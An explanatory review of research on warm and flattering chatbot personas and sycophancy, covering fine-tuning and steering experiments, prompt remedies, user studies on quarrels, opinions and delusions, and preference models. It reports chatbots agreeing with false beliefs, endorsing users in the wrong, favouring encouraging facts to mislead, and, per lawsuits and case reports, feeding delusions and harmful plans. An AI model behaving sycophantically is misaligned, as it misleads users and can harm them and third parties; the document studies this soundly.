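1. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style.
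2. They trained five models on the rewritten answers: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama, 8b and 70b.
3. They put questions with known answers to the original and the warm version of each model. There were 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories.
4. They repeated the questions with an added remark, for example that the user felt sad, and with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

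A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o. The model had to preserve all factual details, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. It was not instructed to agree with the user's beliefs.

The warm models still made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.43.

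| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As written | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

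The table also shows that agreement explains only part of the increase in errors. The warm models' error rate was about seven points higher even when the user had stated no belief to agree with. When the user stated a wrong belief, the increase was roughly four points larger. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models somewhat more sycophantic and, separately, somewhat less accurate.

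### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth caused the effect. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

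In the most informative check, the researchers gave three of the models "cold" training, which used the same conversations but this time with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have got worse too.

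Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked a control with no change of tone. They trained three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original answers often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones. For instance, Llama's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. On the three question sets that both studies used in the same way, the warm rewrites led to lower scores than the original answers in four of nine comparisons, higher scores in four and equal scores in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

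The two results can both be right. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and their models were about the size of Llama-8b, the one that had also lost general knowledge in the *Nature* study. The cold training used only Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Perhaps almost any extra training harms small models, while larger ones are harmed mostly by warm training. Concise, direct answers may also have improved the cold models and hidden some damage. Only a control that trained the larger models without changing their tone would settle that.

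The reply provides much less evidence about agreement. In its sycophancy test, the three models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time before training, so warmth could hardly have made them worse. Another result supports the original worry. When Shi and colleagues trained the models on data closer to the tests, uniformly warm answers lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Answers whose tone suited the task (direct for mathematics, firm where users sought agreement, warm for emotional support) did better than uniform warmth on that measure every time.

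### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Experiments with prompts are closer to what users of presets get. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models the same warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy sometimes fell, but by less than after training and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user stated a wrong belief.

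The wording of the prompt matters. Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer reduced its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%. Telling a model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones gave the best score of all eight. But no prompt came close to removing sycophancy, including one with explicit safeguards against it. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%.

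In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small models play each one. They measured how agreeable each character was with a personality questionnaire, and used 4,950 prompts that stated an opinion and invited the model to agree with it. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in one model, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

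This partly follows from the questionnaire, which counted a preference for avoiding conflict as part of agreeableness. A character can be caring without avoiding conflict, and the study did not test such characters separately. The same nine models also agreed with users less on average when playing a character than when answering as a plain assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of agreement fell from 36% to 5%. So adding a persona doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy, because the plain assistant may already be more sycophantic than most characters a company could write.

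### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

If making a chatbot warmer also makes it agree with users somewhat more, a company could add an instruction against sycophancy to every preset. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested such an instruction on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026).

In one study, researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying confidence. Two AI graders scored the models' replies for excessive agreement, flattery and related faults. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, but replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and sycophancy increased as the user sounded more certain.

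Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped, but having them first rephrase the statement as a question helped more. On the researchers' statistical scale, where lower is better, replies to statements scored 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 with the instruction and 0.16 when the same model rephrased the statement and answered it. They scored −0.55 when a separate model did the rephrasing and the answering model saw only the question.

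That last method would be awkward for a warm preset. In the antibiotics example, the answering model would receive something like "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" and reply correctly, but without any information about the sister. Rephrasing within the same conversation keeps the user's worry visible to the model but leads to a little more sycophancy. The experiment didn't instruct the models to be warm, so it can't show how well either remedy works alongside such an instruction.

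### Why the two traits may be linked

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for why training a model to be warmer could also make it agree with users more. One is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human text learns warmth and accommodation together. The other is that human raters may reward a warm answer over a correct one when they can't have both, which teaches the model to do the same.

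Experiments that alter a model's internal activity suggest that warmth and sycophancy are linked, but only partly. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used steering, in which they computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between examples that showed a trait and examples that did not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B, an older small model, favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer in each test.

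| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, by the standard method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after separating the two directions | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth did not change sycophancy, but warmth rose only slightly and sycophancy was already high. Reducing sycophancy cut warmth by more than half. Separating the two directions mathematically recovered only part of the lost warmth. A company that suppresses sycophancy may therefore make its chatbot colder by accident and face complaints like those about GPT-5.

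Praise seems easier to separate from agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the internal direction for sycophantic praise is almost unrelated to the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. This fits the cold sycophantic reply about the café, which endorsed a bad plan without praise. It also means a company could remove the compliments from a preset without changing its tendency to agree.

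The link between warmth and agreement may depend on how a model is made warm. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model towards its examples, and a general collection of chats probably contains few in which someone kindly tells a user that they are wrong. A model trained on such chats therefore gets little practice at combining warmth with correction. A prompt doesn't change the model itself and can state conditions, such as being direct about facts. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the company rewards. When Shi and colleagues rewarded one model mainly for empathy, it became slightly more sycophantic and less honest, but they did this only once. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement from skilled therapists, but leave open whether either would work.

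### How people respond to friendly disagreement

Even if a company can build a warm chatbot that disagrees, users might not trust it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025; presented at the CHI conference in 2026) varied warmth and agreement separately. Sun and Wang randomly assigned 224 US adults to discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and it either adopted the participant's view or kept giving both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

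| | Adopted the user's view | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found the complimentary chatbot more authentic when it did not simply agree with them, and those who found it less authentic tended to trust it less. Of those who got both compliments and agreement, 26 expressed suspicion in their comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". The compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust. A company might therefore lose little trust by making its friendly persona disagree.

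The neutral chatbot that agreed is more worrying. People took its agreement as sincere, and one participant thought it had agreed because his arguments were good. After the conversation, 72.9% of its users held their original opinion at least as strongly as before, compared with 57.1% of those whose neutral chatbot gave both sides. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory.

The experiment is only a rough test of warmth without agreement. The complimentary prompt suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", so the complimentary style included some agreement. Participants also barely noticed the difference between the two styles, rating them 4.97 and 4.81 out of 7 for friendliness and praise. The effect on authenticity was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the chats lasted under six minutes.

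### What a company would have to measure

OpenAI says that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". No published study appears to have tested this claim on ChatGPT's preset personalities. The experiments above used other prompts, mostly on older or smaller models.

OpenAI illustrates its warmth control with two replies about a job interview, which give a small reason to doubt that warmth can be adjusted without changing content. The less warm reply recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics in advance. The warmer one leaves out both and adds "You've got this", a prediction made without any information about the person's chances. The examples are short and the omissions are minor.

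To support the claim, a company would have to run the same tests with each preset on and off and compare the results.

- **Accuracy when the user is wrong, sad or insistent.** Ordinary tests are not enough. The personas that Naveed and Fain made with prompts scored almost the same on plain questions but very differently once a simulated user argued back.
- **Agreement when the user is right.** A preset could look less sycophantic just by disagreeing more. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can also stop a model from changing its answer for good reasons. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this need not happen. Steering sharply reduced a model's sycophantic agreement while its agreement with correct statements about hard facts stayed above 70%.
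- **Advice with no single right answer.** The company could count the reasons for and against the user's plan, and check whether the recommendation changes with the preset.
- **Praise for good and bad work.** A warm preset may praise more often, but the praise should still fall when the work is worse.
- **Results for each topic.** Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of Claude's personal guidance conversations overall, as Willison quotes, which hid the much higher rate for spirituality.

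The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose that a model answers 20% of questions wrongly with a preset on and 20% with it off, on 500 different questions each time. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points either way. A test of that size could miss most of the average effect in the *Nature* study. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 3,100 questions for each setting, or fewer if the company used the same questions for both. It would need that precision for every preset and every important topic, and also for combinations with the warmth control, custom instructions and memory. If it had trained the model for a preset, it would have to retest the default too, since the reward for the Nerdy style changed answers outside that preset.

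A preset could pass all these comparisons and still be sycophantic, because they show only that it is no worse than the default. OpenAI's statement about the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025 has the same limit. As quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI compared the new version's sycophancy only with that of "the previous GPT-5 personality" and did not say how sycophantic the earlier version had been.

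## What flattering advice does to the people who choose it

A user who picks a flattering persona benefits at once, because agreement and praise are pleasant. Any harms tend to come later and are harder to see. Researchers have looked for them mainly in people's relationships and in their confidence in their own opinions. Almost all of their experiments randomly assigned participants to a chatbot, which lets the researchers tell what effects the chatbot caused. But people who choose flattery may react differently from people who are assigned it.

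### Quarrels and apologies

The most detailed evidence on quarrels comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the published version of the *Science* study mentioned earlier. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a side.

People answering 3,027 ordinary requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, on the most natural reading of the figures. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, so this result doesn't mean that chatbots misjudge half of all quarrels. The models endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging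 a supervisor's signature. The study's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants, who received either endorsement or disapproval. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

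| Effect of endorsement, compared with disapproval | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. One likely reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

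A warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference to either rating in the table. Whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference either. A company could therefore make a disapproving reply friendlier without obviously weakening its effect.

The same participants rated the quality of the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher. They trusted the endorsing chatbot 6% to 9% more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. A company with only these ratings would conclude that endorsement had improved its product.

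The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from endorsement. Disapproval may have made people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. A single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ slightly from those in the *Science* study, but the result suggests that disapproval caused some of the effect there.

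The endorsing chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. However, Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about minor, ambiguous conflicts, partly to avoid distressing participants. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case their extra conviction was not a mistake.

### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

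Friends and relatives can correct a chatbot's bad advice, but only if users keep talking to them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether chatbots that agree with their users weaken those relationships.

In the first study, 228 people said that when they needed advice, they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from people close to them than from AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. The agreeing one provided more of both kinds of support but was no better at giving practical advice. In the third, 592 people had such a conversation and then thought about discussing the same problem with someone they trusted. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

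The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers assigned them to an agreeing, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers designed the topics around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm. The table compares the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one, and its last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

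| Measure | Agreeing compared with neutral | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions (1 to 7) | 5.51, compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points | 0.19 |
| How much better people understood them than the chatbot did | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with others | No clear difference | 0.03 |
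| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Rating themselves above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 |

The fall in satisfaction is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeing chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People apparently saw their friends as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The researchers' analysis suggests this was because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did.

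The agreeing chatbot may not have lowered anyone's satisfaction. The researchers measured satisfaction weekly, but the people without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the beginning and end. The neutral chatbot might have raised satisfaction instead, perhaps because people went back to their friends with a fuller view of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had also listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome.

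The shift towards AI advice, one of the main outcomes, appeared early and lasted all three weeks. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the agreeing chatbot as to close friends and family. They were also keener to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other chatbots.

Participants who talked with the agreeing chatbot felt better after conversations than those who talked with the neutral or challenging one, and they felt increasingly understood by their chatbot. But their emotional well-being ended up no better than that of the other groups.

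### Stronger opinions

Chatbots that agree with people can also make them surer of their political views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control and questioned another's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

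According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and made them more certain by 4.04. The questioning chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. These shifts were small, but they followed a single short conversation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly change how extreme people's attitudes were.

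A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree. Chatbots that supplied supportive facts left people with more extreme attitudes than chatbots that supplied opposing facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, agreement and disagreement had about the same effect on attitudes, but validation was what made the conversations enjoyable.

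The part of sycophancy that people liked was therefore mostly separate from the part that changed their opinions. A chatbot's compliments may do little harm to people who enjoy them. Hearing only one side of the evidence could still make people overconfident, even if they find compliments tiresome.

Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average for intelligence, empathy and other good qualities. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect on self-image after three weeks. The results may not conflict, because Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal problems and used a neutral chatbot as the comparison. Still, the effect on self-image is less well established than the effect on certainty.

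### How true facts can mislead a careful person

A chatbot that says nothing false can mislead even a careful user. An invented example shows this, using odds from a model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose that the café from earlier would fail, and that its would-be owner starts by thinking success and failure equally likely. Two new facts turn up every day, perhaps about rents or rival cafés. Each has a 2 in 5 chance of being encouraging if the café is going to fail and a 3 in 5 chance if it is going to succeed. The owner knows this, so each encouraging fact multiplies the owner's odds of success by 1.5 and each discouraging fact divides them by 1.5:

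odds of success = 1.5^(encouraging facts − discouraging facts)

The chatbot mentions one of the two facts each day. If it picks at random, 40% of the facts the owner hears are encouraging. If it mentions an encouraging fact whenever there is one, the owner hears a discouraging fact only when both are discouraging. That happens on 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of days, so 64% of the facts the owner hears are encouraging. The table shows a typical result after 25 days.

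| | Encouraging facts | Discouraging facts | Owner's estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot picks at random | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| Chatbot favours encouraging facts | 16 | 9 | 94% |
| Same chatbot, but the owner knows how it picks | 16 | 9 | 5% |

In the second row, every fact is true and the owner's arithmetic is right. The owner's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot picked its facts at random. In the third row, the owner knows that this chatbot would find something encouraging to say on most days even if the café were doomed, so the owner gives little weight to good news and a lot to bad news.

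Real users fall between the second row and the third, because they may suspect a chatbot of sycophancy without knowing how strong it is. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from none to total. Their simulated users reasoned perfectly, started undecided and talked for up to 100 rounds. The chatbot supported whichever view the user had just expressed, so chance early in the conversation could lead a user towards the truth or away from it. The researchers counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false view.

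When the chatbot could invent facts and was always sycophantic, half of the unsuspecting users ended up in that state. Restricting it to true facts made such cases rarer, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but didn't solve the problem. Warned users soon learned to ignore a chatbot that invented support for nearly everything they said. They did worse with one that only chose which true facts to present, probably because this is harder to detect. A persona that fawns openly might mislead an experienced user less than one that leaves facts out.

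These simulated users had no other source of information, but the café's would-be owner could stand outside and count the passers-by. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested real people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapting a classic puzzle about number sequences.

1. Each of 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind it. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even.
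2. They rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100.
3. A chatbot showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

Many people would guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot that then shows 8-10-12 has given a true example, but it fits both the wrong guess and the right rule. An example such as 2-8-14 would have exposed the mistake.

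With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot and again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than compliments. The puzzle is abstract and nothing depended on the answer, so the size of the gap may not carry over to decisions people care about. Ordinary chatbots also don't always mislead in this way, since default advice moderated people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

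### Delusions and harm to other people

A small minority seem to suffer far more serious harm. Chandra and colleagues report that a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish beliefs. Serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

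Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports on a later lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT stoked an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers another, which claims that ChatGPT encouraged a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him. These are one side's claims in court, and neither they nor the documented cases can show how often such things happen. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since a person who is becoming delusional may seek out a listener who agrees.

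Less extreme conversations could also distort someone's beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI, found that this risk came most often from sycophantic validation. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Users often sought the validation and built on it, and in most groups of conversations in the study, the risk grew as the conversation went on. The analysis measured the potential for distortion, so it does not show how many users ended up believing something false.

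A chatbot that tells a user what a partner or colleague is secretly thinking has only the user's account to go on, and a wrong guess may hurt the partner or colleague. Flattering advice can also harm a person who never gets an apology, or a sister in chemotherapy whose visitor arrives with a cold. None of these people chose the persona, and the user's willingness to accept the risk does not determine whether it is fair to them.

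The people most at risk may also be the most likely to choose an agreeable persona. The distressed or isolated Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study often deliberately sought affirmation. The effects that Ibrahim and colleagues measured were no worse for people with weaker social ties, but those were mild changes in ordinary users, so they are weak evidence about who is at risk of delusion.

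### The cost of leaving the default

The most important comparison for a persona menu is between the flattering preset and the default, for harms as well as preferences. Most of the experiments compare agreement with disapproval or neutrality. That is a larger change than switching from a default that already flatters somewhat, so the switch probably harms a user less than the experiments suggest. People who never open the menu already experience part of the harm because the default flatters them too.

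In the number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Among people who used the confirming chatbot, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the result with the ordinary chatbot. If that holds more widely, the default chatbot's behavior matters more than which presets users can choose, at least when those presets are only slightly more flattering than the default.

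Choosing a mildly flattering persona therefore probably does a typical user little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects add up across hundreds of millions of users and might grow over months or years of use. The effects might also level off. No experiment described here lasted longer than three weeks, so the long-term effect is unknown. A user who gets real comfort from the persona could reasonably accept losing a fifth of a point of social satisfaction, provided they knew about the loss.

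### What a user could notice

People's choices are better evidence of what is good for them when they can see the drawbacks. People notice some kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: fawning, excitement and uncritical agreement. Readers who saw more fawning thought worse of the chatbot, and those who saw more excitement thought better of it. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations with their opinions of it. The readers were judging other people's conversations, and undeserved agreement is presumably harder to spot when the chatbot is agreeing with you.

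In the other experiments, people often mistook agreement for fairness. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants frequently called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The costs described above differ a good deal in how visible they are likely to be.

| Cost | Could the user notice? |
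|---|---|
| Exaggerated praise | Often, because it is there in the reply. |
| Facts that the chatbot left out | Rarely, without checking another source. |
| Too much confidence | Hardly ever, because it feels the same as being right. |
| A quarrel that drags on | Yes, but the user may blame the other person. |
| Less enjoyment of friends' company | Perhaps, but few people would connect it with a chatbot. |
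| Money lost on a bad plan | Yes, but only once it has gone. |
| Harm to someone else | Only if that person speaks up or the harm is obvious. |

A user who finds the praise silly can change the settings. The other drawbacks are hard to notice, so people can't easily learn from experience that they chose badly. Hall and Hart's participants felt they had learned more from a chatbot that challenged them, but someone who has used only an agreeable one has nothing to compare it with.

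Suspicion alone may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. A deliberate test is more reliable. Some of the Reddit users compared different chatbots' answers or checked whether one stayed consistent. The café's would-be owner could open a new chat with memory turned off, write as a sceptical friend who thinks the lease is a mistake, and see whether the chatbot agrees with that too.

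## Which of a user's preferences should count

Even a user who knew all the drawbacks of flattery would have to weigh them against the pleasure of being praised. A company that wants to help with that choice has several kinds of evidence about what the user wants, and these can conflict.

In a hypothetical example, Nora is writing her first novel and shows each chapter to a chatbot. For a month she has switched between a candid persona and a flattering one. She clicks thumbs-up on most of the flattering replies and few of the candid ones, yet her custom instructions say "Be honest with me, I want to get better." She is tired of switching and wants to keep one persona.

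| Kind of preference | What it means | Evidence about Nora | Setting it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | What her choices or ratings indicate that she wants | Her thumbs-up clicks | Flattering |
| Stated | What she says she wants when asked in general terms | Her custom instructions | Candid |
| Reflective | What she would still want after informed and unhurried thought | None yet | Unknown |

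Nora may be sincere in both cases. A click records whether she liked one reply, while the instruction describes the kind of reader she hopes to have. The line between behaviour and stated preference is also less clear than the table suggests, because typing an instruction into the settings is behaviour too. A company that trains on thumbs-up clicks counts her choice to click but ignores her choice to write the instruction.

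### Two selves in one user

Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the guest had been eating salad instead, the host would probably be right to refill the bowl.

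Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self.

1. The user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos.
2. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
3. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability *q*.
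4. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
5. The deliberate self decides whether to visit at all, knowing that the impulsive self may make the visit too long.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". If the user visits, the expected length and value of the visit are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit the deliberate self wanted, and the second covers the overrun. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

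| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Value to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A company that sees only the middle column will think each step down the table is an improvement, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net value. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. Even a company with no interest in profit could therefore make this mistake by treating use as a measure of value.

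More tempting content can still be better for the user. If *v* in this example rose with moreishness, as 3 + 2p, the value of a visit would increase from 4 to 5 at p = 0.5 before falling to zero at about p = 0.88. Warmth might work the same way. Up to a point, a friendly manner could bring Nora back to her manuscript more often than she had planned and make the time more useful.

The model fits social media feeds better than chatbots. Someone scrolling a feed gets the next item with almost no effort, whereas Nora has to paste in a chapter or write a message, which gives her deliberate self more chances to stop. A reply that ends by offering to look at the next chapter removes some of that effort. The model also assumes that the content and the user's tastes stay the same, so it can't represent praise that becomes less enjoyable with repetition or a user who comes to need it.

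### Two candid chats or six flattering ones

A week of Nora's chats shows how far engagement and value can diverge. She has two chats with the candid persona, and each is worth 3 to her when she thinks about it later. With the flattering persona, she has six. The first is worth 1 because it encourages her to carry on. Each later chat is worth −0.5 because she learns nothing new and loses time for writing.

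| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chats | 2 | 6 |
| Calculation | 3 + 3 | 1 + 5 × (−0.5) |
| Total value | 6 | −1.5 |

The flattering persona leads the candid one on engagement by 6 to 2 but trails it on value by −1.5 to 6. Nora would have been better off not using the flattering persona at all that week, although a single flattering chat would have done her some good.

The result depends on the value given to each chat. If each of the later flattering chats were worth 1, the two personas would tie at 6, and a lonely user might well value those chats that highly. The result also depends on when Nora assigns the values. If she rated her enjoyment as she read, and gave each flattering chat a 2 and each candid one a 1, the flattering persona would win 12 to 2.

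Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective, without arguing for it, that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. This is plausible for potato chips, but a deliberate self can have faults too. If Nora were so hard on herself that she counted every comfort as wasted time, her considered judgement would undervalue encouragement that helped her.

### What people say they want and what they reward

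Companies that ask users for their preferences usually ask in general terms. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well answers to such questions match people's ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023.

1. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI's answers had qualities such as being factual, helpful, safe or creative.
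2. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models, out of 21, answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100.
3. Chen and colleagues measured concrete features in the 29,347 rated answers. They chose seven of these to match qualities in the survey, and added others, such as length, that the survey had not mentioned.
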